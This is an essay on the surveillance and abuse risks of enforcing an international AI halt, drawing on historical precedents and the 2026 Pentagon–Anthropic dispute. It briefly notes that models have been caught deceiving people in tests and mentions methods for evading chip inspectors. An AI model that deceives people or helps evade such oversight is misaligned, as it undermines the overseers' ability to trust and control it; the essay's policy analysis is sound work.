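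Astral Codex Ten argues that the worry about home computers is far-fetched. The largest training run spread over scattered machines has reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and even that used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could link together in secret. The plan would never require owners of these devices to have a licence. If production were on course to double, it would cap and tax sales, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

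Redesigning chips would be much less intrusive than monitoring them, and it could work for new devices. But the estimate assumes today's algorithms. If algorithms improve at the historical rate for three more years, 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the world's devices would be enough to match a present-day frontier model. Redesigning chips also wouldn't affect the billions of older devices already in people's homes.

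### Telegrams, census forms and phone records

Scher and colleagues say that narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse. They cite the US government's extensive surveillance, including of its own people, as a precedent for their verification system. The history of that surveillance gives some idea of how well limits on such powers hold.

During the Second World War, American military censors lawfully read international telegrams. In August 1945, as the war ended, the Army asked the three main telegraph companies to keep handing over copies. They agreed, and asked for assurances that the government would not prosecute them. The arrangement, called Project SHAMROCK, passed to the National Security Agency (NSA) and lasted until May 1975. No court had issued a warrant for it. Towards the end, NSA analysts picked out about 150,000 telegrams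 a month to read. The Church Committee, a US Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, judged it probably the largest government programme ever to intercept Americans' messages.

The Army had mainly wanted foreign governments' messages. In the 1960s the companies began moving from paper to magnetic tape, which made the telegrams much easier to search, and the FBI and other agencies gave the NSA lists of people to look out for. Between 1967 and 1973 the NSA's lists included about 1,650 Americans, among them opponents of the Vietnam War. The NSA didn't need new access for this, because it was already receiving the telegrams. Optical taps in a data centre could also be turned to surveillance. A government might install them to check whether chips were training a model, and find years later that better software could search the same traffic for names.

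A government can also legally change what a register is used for. Before the 1940 census, President Franklin Roosevelt promised Americans that their answers would remain confidential. In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the Census Bureau give personal information to other agencies. The demographer William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson reported in 2007 finding records of one such disclosure. In August 1943 the Treasury asked for the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the bureau supplied information on 79 people within about a week. The bureau's counts for small areas had already helped the Army plan the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast to camps.

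The disclosure was small, and confidentiality returned when that part of the law lapsed in 1947. But people who had answered the census in 1940 could not withdraw their answers in 1942. A chip register would be much less dangerous at first, because it would mostly list companies and buildings. If the limit for registration were five chips or fewer, it would also list small research groups and enthusiasts with a rack of equipment at home. The country's legislature could end any promise to use the register only for the halt.

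The phone-records programme had more safeguards than either of these. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 a secret court accepted that this could cover the call records of most Americans, reasoning that the NSA needed the whole collection to find the few useful records in it. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

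Analysts could start a search only from a number they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism, but they could then follow the calls outwards for three steps. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, calculated in 2014 that if each phone had been in touch with 75 others, one search would reach 75 × 75 × 75 numbers, or more than 420,000. The NSA also broke the rule about starting numbers. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on an automatic alert list had met the standard.

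The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders. The oversight board found no investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme, and Congress voted the next month to end bulk collection.

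The same reasoning could apply to hidden chips. Scher and colleagues propose looking for them partly through electricity use and sales records. A secret cluster could be in any warehouse, and eventually in any house, so an agency could argue that everybody's electricity records were relevant to the search. If one missed cluster really could lead to a catastrophe, the agency would have a better case than the NSA had.

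Both American programmes ended, and much of the abuse ended with them. But SHAMROCK had lasted thirty years by then, and the phone programme had run for nine years under a court that was supposed to supervise it. The officials in charge told the public about each programme only when someone else had already revealed it or was about to.

### The plutonium police state that did not arrive

In the 1970s several writers made almost the same forecast about nuclear power that Hodak makes about AI. Governments expected uranium to run short and planned to fuel reactors with plutonium, which reactors produce and chemical plants can separate from spent fuel. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb, and the industry would have handled many tonnes a year.

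In a 1975 article in the *Harvard Civil Rights–Civil Liberties Law Review*, Russell Ayres argued that plutonium would give governments a rational reason to gather intelligence on the whole civilian population. If any were stolen, he wrote, the case for searching the entire country to recover it would be overwhelming. A British royal commission led by the physicist Brian Flowers reached a similar view in 1976. It feared that surveillance would grow slowly with the stock of plutonium, until a serious incident forced the government into measures that the public would have rejected earlier but that a country dependent on plutonium could no longer avoid. The Austrian writer Robert Jungk went further, arguing in *Der Atomstaat* (1977) that nuclear power itself would lead to an authoritarian state.

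Some of this happened. In 1976 West German intelligence officers secretly planted a microphone in the home of Klaus Traube, a manager at a company building a plutonium-fuelled reactor, because they wrongly suspected him of links to terrorists. Britain passed a law the same year to arm the police who guarded its nuclear sites, and nuclear workers in many countries have had to undergo security vetting. But no democracy put its general population under surveillance to protect plutonium.

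One reason is that the plutonium economy barely developed. Uranium turned out to be plentiful, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners expected. In 1977, President Jimmy Carter indefinitely postponed the commercial separation of plutonium in the United States, partly because he feared it would spread nuclear weapons. West Germany finished the reactor that Traube's company had worked on but never started it up. The forecast was therefore never fully tested, and the warnings may have helped prevent what they described.

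This prediction was partly tested in Britain and France. Britain accumulated about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium, and France still separates plutonium and moves it by road under armed guard, but neither country became a police state. The material stayed at a small number of sites with a limited number of vetted workers, and nobody is known to have stolen enough for a bomb, so the crisis that Ayres and the Flowers commission feared never came.

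This is good evidence for Astral Codex Ten's view that a government can guard something very dangerous without watching everyone, as long as the dangerous thing stays in a few places. That is easier with plutonium than with AI, because the amount needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics. The IAEA plans its inspections around a figure of 8 kilograms, which it hasn't needed to lower for decades. An authority that relied on a limit of 16 chips might have to lower it every year.

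## Research bans and official secrecy

To keep its chip limit in place for decades, the authority would have to slow research that lets people do more with fewer chips. Under the MIRI draft, every member state would outlaw some kinds of AI research and monitor the people able to do it. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent American restrictions on publishing nuclear research, which date from 1946. Officials have used those restrictions to protect the country and sometimes themselves.

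### Deciding what is forbidden

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by one of the MIRI draft's authors, is the most detailed study of how to police such a ban. It separates controlled research, which people could do under monitoring, from banned research. The ban would cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable. It might also cover the design of better AI chips and work that would help people evade inspectors, such as methods for training one model across many scattered machines.

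Nobody has yet drawn the exact line between banned and permitted research, and Scher and colleagues deliberately leave it open. It would be hard to draw, because a more efficient training method could help a hospital build a cheap scan reader and a hidden laboratory build a more capable general model. They want the restrictions, which already exempt specific applications, to be "as narrow as possible". They hope for negligible damage outside AI but accept that the ban may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". The ban might later extend to approaches that don't use today's neural networks, since some of those could need far less hardware.

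Monitoring chips would not be enough to enforce a research ban. Scher cites an analysis by a MIRI colleague, Peter Barnett, who found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s would cost roughly $250,000 at 2025 prices. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so people trying to advance the state of the art would eventually need more chips and become easier to catch. Until then, the authority would need other ways to find them.

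### Policing the researchers

The number of people to watch depends on who counts as a possible offender. The technical staff of the leading AI companies number in the thousands, while all software engineers and chip-company employees together number in the tens of millions. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate, and lists 28 measures that governments could use to check on them or on their employers. Some are familiar from arms control and white-collar crime:

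- Besides the interviews and workplace auditors that the MIRI draft provides for, governments could reward informers. An American programme for reporting financial crime, which Scher offers as a model, pays informers 10 to 30 percent of the money that the government collects.
- Police could run sting operations, offering researchers jobs on fake secret projects to see who accepted.
- Researchers in sensitive fields could have to register their plans in advance and submit their results for review before publishing them.
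- They might have to work in secure rooms without their phones, on computers that recorded what they did.
- Software could scan everything that people typed into monitored AI systems, and everything that came back, for signs of banned research.

Scher also suggests lie detectors. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not established that polygraphs work for screening, but even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. Relying on weak signals is risky when so many people are screened. In 2003 the US National Research Council worked through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. An AI authority using such a test would have a long list of innocent suspects, and its officials could choose which of them to pursue.

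The MIRI draft leaves penalties to each state, but Scher thinks they could plausibly include prison. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If so, most researchers would obey without home searches, and the authority could reserve its harshest methods for a few suspects.

Scher warns that bad actors could use these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and proposes some protections. An official from the researcher's own country could oversee interviews, and an international judge, appointed with that country's consent, could approve search warrants. Automated tools could report only the signs of a violation. These protections would help most against overreaching foreign inspectors, and less when a researcher's own government wanted an excuse to search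 the researcher's house, because that government would supply the official overseeing the interview.

### The Sanders bill

No government has adopted a ban like this one, but US Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. People who violated or evaded it would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face "the corporate death penalty", according to the sponsors' release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

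The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That threshold is ten times the MIRI draft's upper limit. The sponsors' summaries describe a ban on building and releasing systems, not on publishing ideas, so the bill is narrower than MIRI's plan in that respect too.

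Its definitions are less narrow. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Models already on sale arguably fit that description. The bill as introduced narrowed the definition to systems that exceed human abilities across most domains. But it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Researchers have caught many existing models deceiving people in tests. If the prison terms apply to this part of the bill, a prosecutor could threaten almost any large AI developer.

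The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, the Associated Press reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both houses in the midterm elections, Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence, could also veto it.

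### The radiation experiments

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put US nuclear technology under a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created a category of secret information called restricted data. The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material inside them, and using that material for power. A document ordinarily becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data was secret from the moment of its creation, wherever it came from, until the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". A court could sentence someone to death for passing it on with intent to injure the United States.

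The commission soon also used classification to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits. On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood, writing for the commission, told an official at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, not to release any document that referred to experiments with humans and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He wanted such documents classified "secret", though he did not claim that they would help an enemy build a bomb.

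As part of the experiments, doctors working for the bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between April 1945 and July 1947. They wanted to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it, because the programme's workers were handling it every day. The first patient, Ebb Cade, was a construction worker who had broken several bones in a car crash. Hardly any of the 18 seem to have known they were being given plutonium.

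The public learned most of the story only in the 1990s. In November 1993 the *Albuquerque Tribune* identified several of the patients, and two months later President Bill Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. The committee reported in October 1995 that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracer, as hospitals still do, and probably harmed nobody. But officials had kept some of the others secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, and the Atomic Energy Commission had asked its public-relations and insurance staff to check medical papers before releasing them. In 1996, 49 years after Haywood's memo, the government agreed to pay $4.8 million in compensation for 12 people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium, nearly all of whom had died by then.

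The injections started before the 1946 law, so the law didn't cause them, but secrecy did keep the patients and their families from finding out and suing. An AI authority would have its own mistakes to hide, such as an inspector who leaked a model, a raid on the wrong laboratory, or a dangerous experiment at a site it had exempted. An honest account of any of these might include details of banned research, so officials could be deciding whether to withhold evidence against their own agency.

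### The Oppenheimer hearing

Governments can also use the rules on access to secrets to punish people for their opinions. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and later chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers. In 1949 the advisers recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Four years later William Borden, a former congressional aide who had supported building it, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance to see secret information and drew up charges against him.

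Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned Communist friends and relatives, whom the government already knew about when it cleared him in 1947. The government had grounds for concern, because he admitted that in 1943 he had lied to Army security officers about a friend who had approached him on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

The hearing took place in April and May 1954. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and reported on them to Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, who had quarrelled with Oppenheimer for years. The defence lawyers had no clearance, so they could not see some of the documents the other side used. All three panel members agreed that Oppenheimer was loyal, but two recommended against restoring his clearance, partly because they found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing.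 One day before the clearance was due to expire, the commissioners voted four to one against restoring it, officially because of his character and associations.

Oppenheimer died in 1967. On 16 December 2022, 68 years after the decision, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled it on the grounds that the commission had broken its own rules.

Loyalty checks also covered people who had no access to secrets. In 1949 newspapers reported that a Communist graduate student held one of the commission's fellowships for unclassified research. Congress responded by requiring the FBI to investigate everyone who received such a fellowship.

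Permission to do controlled AI research would work much like a security clearance, since an expert who lost it could not legally continue in the field. Scher expects some of the most likely violators to be academics who "may be ideologically motivated". That seems plausible, but it would give investigators a reason to look into researchers' beliefs. A scientist who publicly called the halt a mistake could look like a suspect. Scher considers informers one of the measures least open to abuse, because encouraging people to report secret projects is not very invasive. Borden's letter is some reason to doubt this, and a cash reward would tempt people to denounce rivals.

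### The *Progressive* case

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public documents, factory tours and interviews. Its purpose was to show that secrecy kept the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The government argued that Morland's sources didn't matter, because information about weapon design was restricted data even if a private citizen had worked it out alone.

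On 26 March Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish. Warren knew of no earlier order like it in American history, but feared that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear annihilation. During the case, a researcher helping the defence found a government report with much of the same information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Officials had declassified the report by mistake, and then withdrew it.

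In September, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that revealed much of what the government wanted to protect, and the government dropped its suit. The order had lasted about six months. The magazine published Morland's article in November, and nobody is known to have used it to build a hydrogen bomb. Because the government dropped the suit before the appeals court ruled, no court has settled whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret.

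A ban on AI research could expand in the same way, from a secret training method to anything that might help a reader reconstruct it. For example, a survey of published papers might reveal such a method even if none of them described it in full. As algorithms improved, previously harmless work could also become dangerous. The staff who decided what to ban would have reason to be strict, because they would be blamed if they permitted something catastrophic, while few people would notice a useful discovery that never happened.

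The category of secret nuclear information did shrink at times. In the mid-1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission released much of its reactor technology so that companies could build power stations. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened up their research on controlled fusion. AI companies would presumably press for similar releases, but fear of superintelligence would be governments' main reason to refuse, and a stronger one than any they had for keeping reactor designs secret.

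### Secrets worth keeping

Some nuclear secrecy was justified. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists got a misleading result from less pure graphite and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. They never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Historians disagree about how much the graphite mistake mattered, but withholding the measurement did little harm and may have helped a great deal. The physicist Klaus Fuchs probably saved Soviet scientists a year or more by giving bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

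Szilard and Fermi withheld research before any law required it, and could rely on their colleagues to do the same because nearly all of them feared a German bomb. AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous or close, so voluntary silence would probably fail. That disagreement is an argument for a legal ban, but it also means governments would probably have to enforce the ban against many people who sincerely thought it was wrong.

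Outsiders also corrected some of the nuclear abuses, but this took six months for *The Progressive* and nearly half a century for the plutonium patients' families. The magazine's editors knew what the government was doing to them and could fight it in court and in the press, while the families didn't know there was anything to fight. Oppenheimer knew, but the law then gave someone in his position little chance of a fair appeal. A deadline for releasing documents and a right to challenge the loss of a research permit before an independent judge would have helped more in these cases than a promise that the ban would be narrow.

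### Whether AI research would be easier to abuse

In 1946 the American government owned nearly all of the country's nuclear facilities and paid most of the scientists who understood them. AI research, by contrast, has developed openly at universities and private companies around the world. Governments could not quietly make it secret, because thousands of researchers would notice when their papers stopped appearing, and some of their employers could afford to challenge the restrictions in court.

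Cryptography is a closer comparison than physics. Scher cites the Invention Secrecy Act as a precedent. In 1978 the US government used the act to impose a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Davida and the university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within about two months.

The leading AI companies now keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether a company was protecting a trade secret, obeying the ban or helping a government hide something. Companies might also welcome official secrecy if it kept their competitors from catching up.

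A worldwide ban would also remove some of the ways around censorship that limited earlier abuses. Hansen's letter made the court order against *The Progressive* pointless, and a foreign newspaper could have done the same. The MIRI draft's ban on publication would apply in every member state, so an American researcher could not get around it by sending a suppressed paper to a journal in Europe. Researchers in China have no First Amendment and no courts independent of the ruling party. Their government can already imprison them under its broad state secrets laws, but an international agreement would give it a respectable reason to do so.

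AI may also take over much of the banned research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Monitoring these systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists. But people give the systems their instructions, and the same model can write code for a shop's website or a banned experiment. To detect such experiments, an authority would have to scan the requests of ordinary users, who greatly outnumber researchers.

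Secrecy could also affect the decision to end the halt. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions after researchers had spent years solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Anyone arguing that the halt had lasted too long, or that governments were about to end it too soon, would need evidence of how capable models were and how well people could control them. Much of that evidence might come from restricted research, which the authority could review before anyone else saw it.

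## Permission to build or sell AI used as political leverage

A government that can refuse permission to train or sell AI can ask for something in return for granting it. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would control many of these permissions. The permissions have a safety purpose, but the two governments could also use them to bargain over trade, minerals and votes at the United Nations.

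The abuse would probably start with a standard vague enough to justify either approval or refusal, such as whether a model's capabilities look worrying. An official could then delay a company's application without refusing it, by repeatedly asking for more information. The company can't wait months for a court to rule, because it is paying for its chips and its competitors may already have their approvals. Someone could then let the company know that the review would go faster if it dropped a lawsuit or built its next factory somewhere else. Nobody has to write the demand down, so if the company gives in, the official's file would show only a safety review that ended in approval. A company that knows what the government wants may even offer it without being asked. A country under the same pressure might have no court to go to.

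### Patel's argument about vague terms

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argued that the vocabulary of AI safety suits this kind of abuse because terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" can mean whatever a government wants. Officials could call a model manipulative because it told users that the administration's tariffs were a mistake, or a threat to national security because it refused to help with mass surveillance. They could even forbid companies to give a model its own sense of right and wrong, on the grounds that it might disobey.

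Patel writes about domestic regulation, not a treaty, and accepts that some regulation is inevitable and could help companies coordinate on safety. Patel would ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuse of AI, but admits not knowing how to design a regulator that wouldn't tempt a power-hungry leader. Patel also joined a brief supporting the AI company Anthropic in the dispute that prompted the essay, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

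Patel ended the essay by reserving the right to change position, and has since done so on timing. Patel had guessed that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Patel does not appear to have withdrawn the argument about vague terms, but the new forecast gives some reason to doubt it. In March Patel conceded that private control would be unacceptable if only one company could build AI strong enough to take over the world, but expected many competitors instead. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, one company seems more likely to pull far ahead.

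### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Dean Ball, who worked in the Trump White House at the time, told Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* that this agreement kept basically the same restrictions.

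That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to decide whether to kill someone. Pentagon officials replied that no supplier should have a veto over military operations.

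On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Alternatively, Hegseth said, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. That law, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence. No court has decided whether it could force a company to hand over an AI model on terms the company rejects. The threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Anthropic as too dangerous to use and the second treated it as a supplier the country needs.

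Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two laws. One, passed after a 2010 Senate report on cyberattacks, lets the defence secretary keep suppliers out of sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

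Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March. It told the appeals court in Washington that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. On 8 April that court declined to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law while it considered the case, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges gave more weight to the military's needs in the war with Iran, which had begun within days of the dispute. Anthropic could afford to wait, but a start-up whose main customers were defence contractors might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms before that ruling.

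On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had stretched the older law far beyond its purpose. But on 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation under the 2018 law, two to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's good intentions made no difference.

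Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and by mid-November the court had not ruled. For now, the Pentagon can bar contractors from using Claude in defence work. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases.

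### Whether the security reason was a pretext

The strongest evidence of a pretext comes from what officials did around the time of the designation. The only risk analysis was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after the public announcements. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it, and his reasons included the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's most powerful model. Michael had also warned in the memorandum of back doors that would let Anthropic tamper with Claude during a war, but the government later backed away from this claim in Lin's court and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other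 AI models.

Other parts of the story are much weaker evidence. The Pentagon had an ordinary reason to reject Anthropic's terms, because an army can't safely rely on a product that its supplier might withdraw in a dispute over what counts as surveillance. Patel would probably have turned the deal down too, and thinks the government could simply have used another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, but agrees with Lin that courts must be able to review claims about national security. The insults in the announcements show that Trump and Hegseth were angry, but they could also have been sincerely worried about relying on Anthropic.

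The Washington court found no causal link between Anthropic's criticism and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. This clears the government of punishing speech but hardly of using a security power as leverage, since Hegseth had told Anthropic in advance that it would face the designation unless it accepted the Pentagon's contract terms. On the majority's reading of the 2018 law, the refusal to remove limits could itself count as the security risk, much as Patel had feared. Another article in the National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), notes that the government could now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions get in its way.

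### The June order

The government acted against Anthropic again on 12 June, this time through export controls. It ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Associated Press, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, ABC News, 2026). Anthropic had released Fable to the public that week and had limited access to the more advanced Mythos because of cybersecurity fears. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, probably because an online service can't quickly check every user's citizenship.

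Anthropic said the directive did not specify the government's security concerns. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary system for vetting advanced models before release. The government lifted the June directive after about three weeks. Lin's ruling in the Pentagon case took more than five months, so an order that lasts only a few weeks could easily cause harm before a court rules on it.

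The evidence of pretext is weaker here. The lack of a stated reason is suspicious, especially as the government was fighting the same company in two courts. But Anthropic's caution about Mythos suggests that officials could have had a real concern. Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding", a much milder word than it used about the Pentagon in court. The quick reversal could reflect either a corrected mistake or a private bargain, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing the government's reasons.

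Some supporters of a halt welcomed the order anyway. Shapira argued in mid-June, in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, that it proved a government could stop an AI model, despite thinking the motives were bad and the execution clownish. The host Prakash Narayanan agreed about the precedent but found such unstructured regulation "selective and vengeful almost". Shapira's reaction is understandable in someone who expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, but it suggests that an authority that abused its power to stop AI might get little criticism from the people most committed to a halt.

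Both orders were national acts under American law. A treaty would add written limits and give a second government a veto, but the United States would hold the other veto. In 2026 the US government used a security power to punish a company that had rejected its contract terms, and shut down a commercial product within hours without giving a specific reason. Anthropic could sue, and it has so far kept its two limits. A foreign company would have less protection. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the American Constitution, so a Korean or French developer could not have won on the free-speech grounds that persuaded Lin.

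### Export licences as bargaining chips

Governments also use such permissions against each other, as China and the United States both did within a week in April 2025. Two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require export licences for several rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. Its commerce ministry cited national security and the duty to prevent the spread of weapons. Carmakers in several countries soon ran short of magnets and had to stop some production. The United States told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 AI chip in China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

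In July the US government told Nvidia that it would grant the licences after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the permission was part of a trade deal that restarted shipments of magnets. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would also give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China, and said the government had first demanded 20 percent. In December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, in return for a 25 percent share. The next month the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips passing through the United States, which gave it a way to collect its share.

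The revenue share is hard to explain as a safety measure, because a chip that could help a Chinese weapons programme is no safer after Nvidia has paid 15 percent of the price to the US Treasury. Critics also noted that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the main export-control law forbids fees for licence applications. The administration argued that without the sales, China would rely on its own chips and become independent of American technology sooner. That is a reasonable argument for allowing the sales, but it doesn't explain the payment. The original restriction may well have been imposed in good faith, but once it existed, officials could sell an exception to it.

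The previous administration had used access to chips more openly to reward cooperation. In January 2025 President Biden's government published a rule that divided the world into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced American AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Britain, Japan and Germany | Almost unlimited |
| Middle | About 120, including Poland, Switzerland and India | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies |
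| Adversaries | About two dozen, including China and Russia | Almost none |

A country in the middle tier could double its allowance by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, energy and security. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, so the rule treated Germany and Poland differently although they share a single market. Poland's government complained, and Nvidia campaigned against the rule.

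The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which had sorted countries into tiers for chip exports, in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. It negotiated with individual countries instead. That month the United Arab Emirates got access to large numbers of chips and promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. The tiers had insulted some allies, but every country could see the limits that applied to it and its neighbours. With separate deals, each government had to find out for itself what Washington wanted.

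### Two founders and everyone else

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the best-known agreement that gives some countries a permanently higher rank than others. It recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1 January 1967, which limits the group to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections, which the treaty doesn't require of the five. In return, the five promised to help with civilian nuclear power and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members have complained for decades that the five have not kept their promise on disarmament. India refused to join, and in 1998 its envoy Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid".

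The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal, but it has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Most countries preferred a lower rank to living among dozens of nuclear powers. Countries that fear superintelligence might accept a two-country council for a similar reason.

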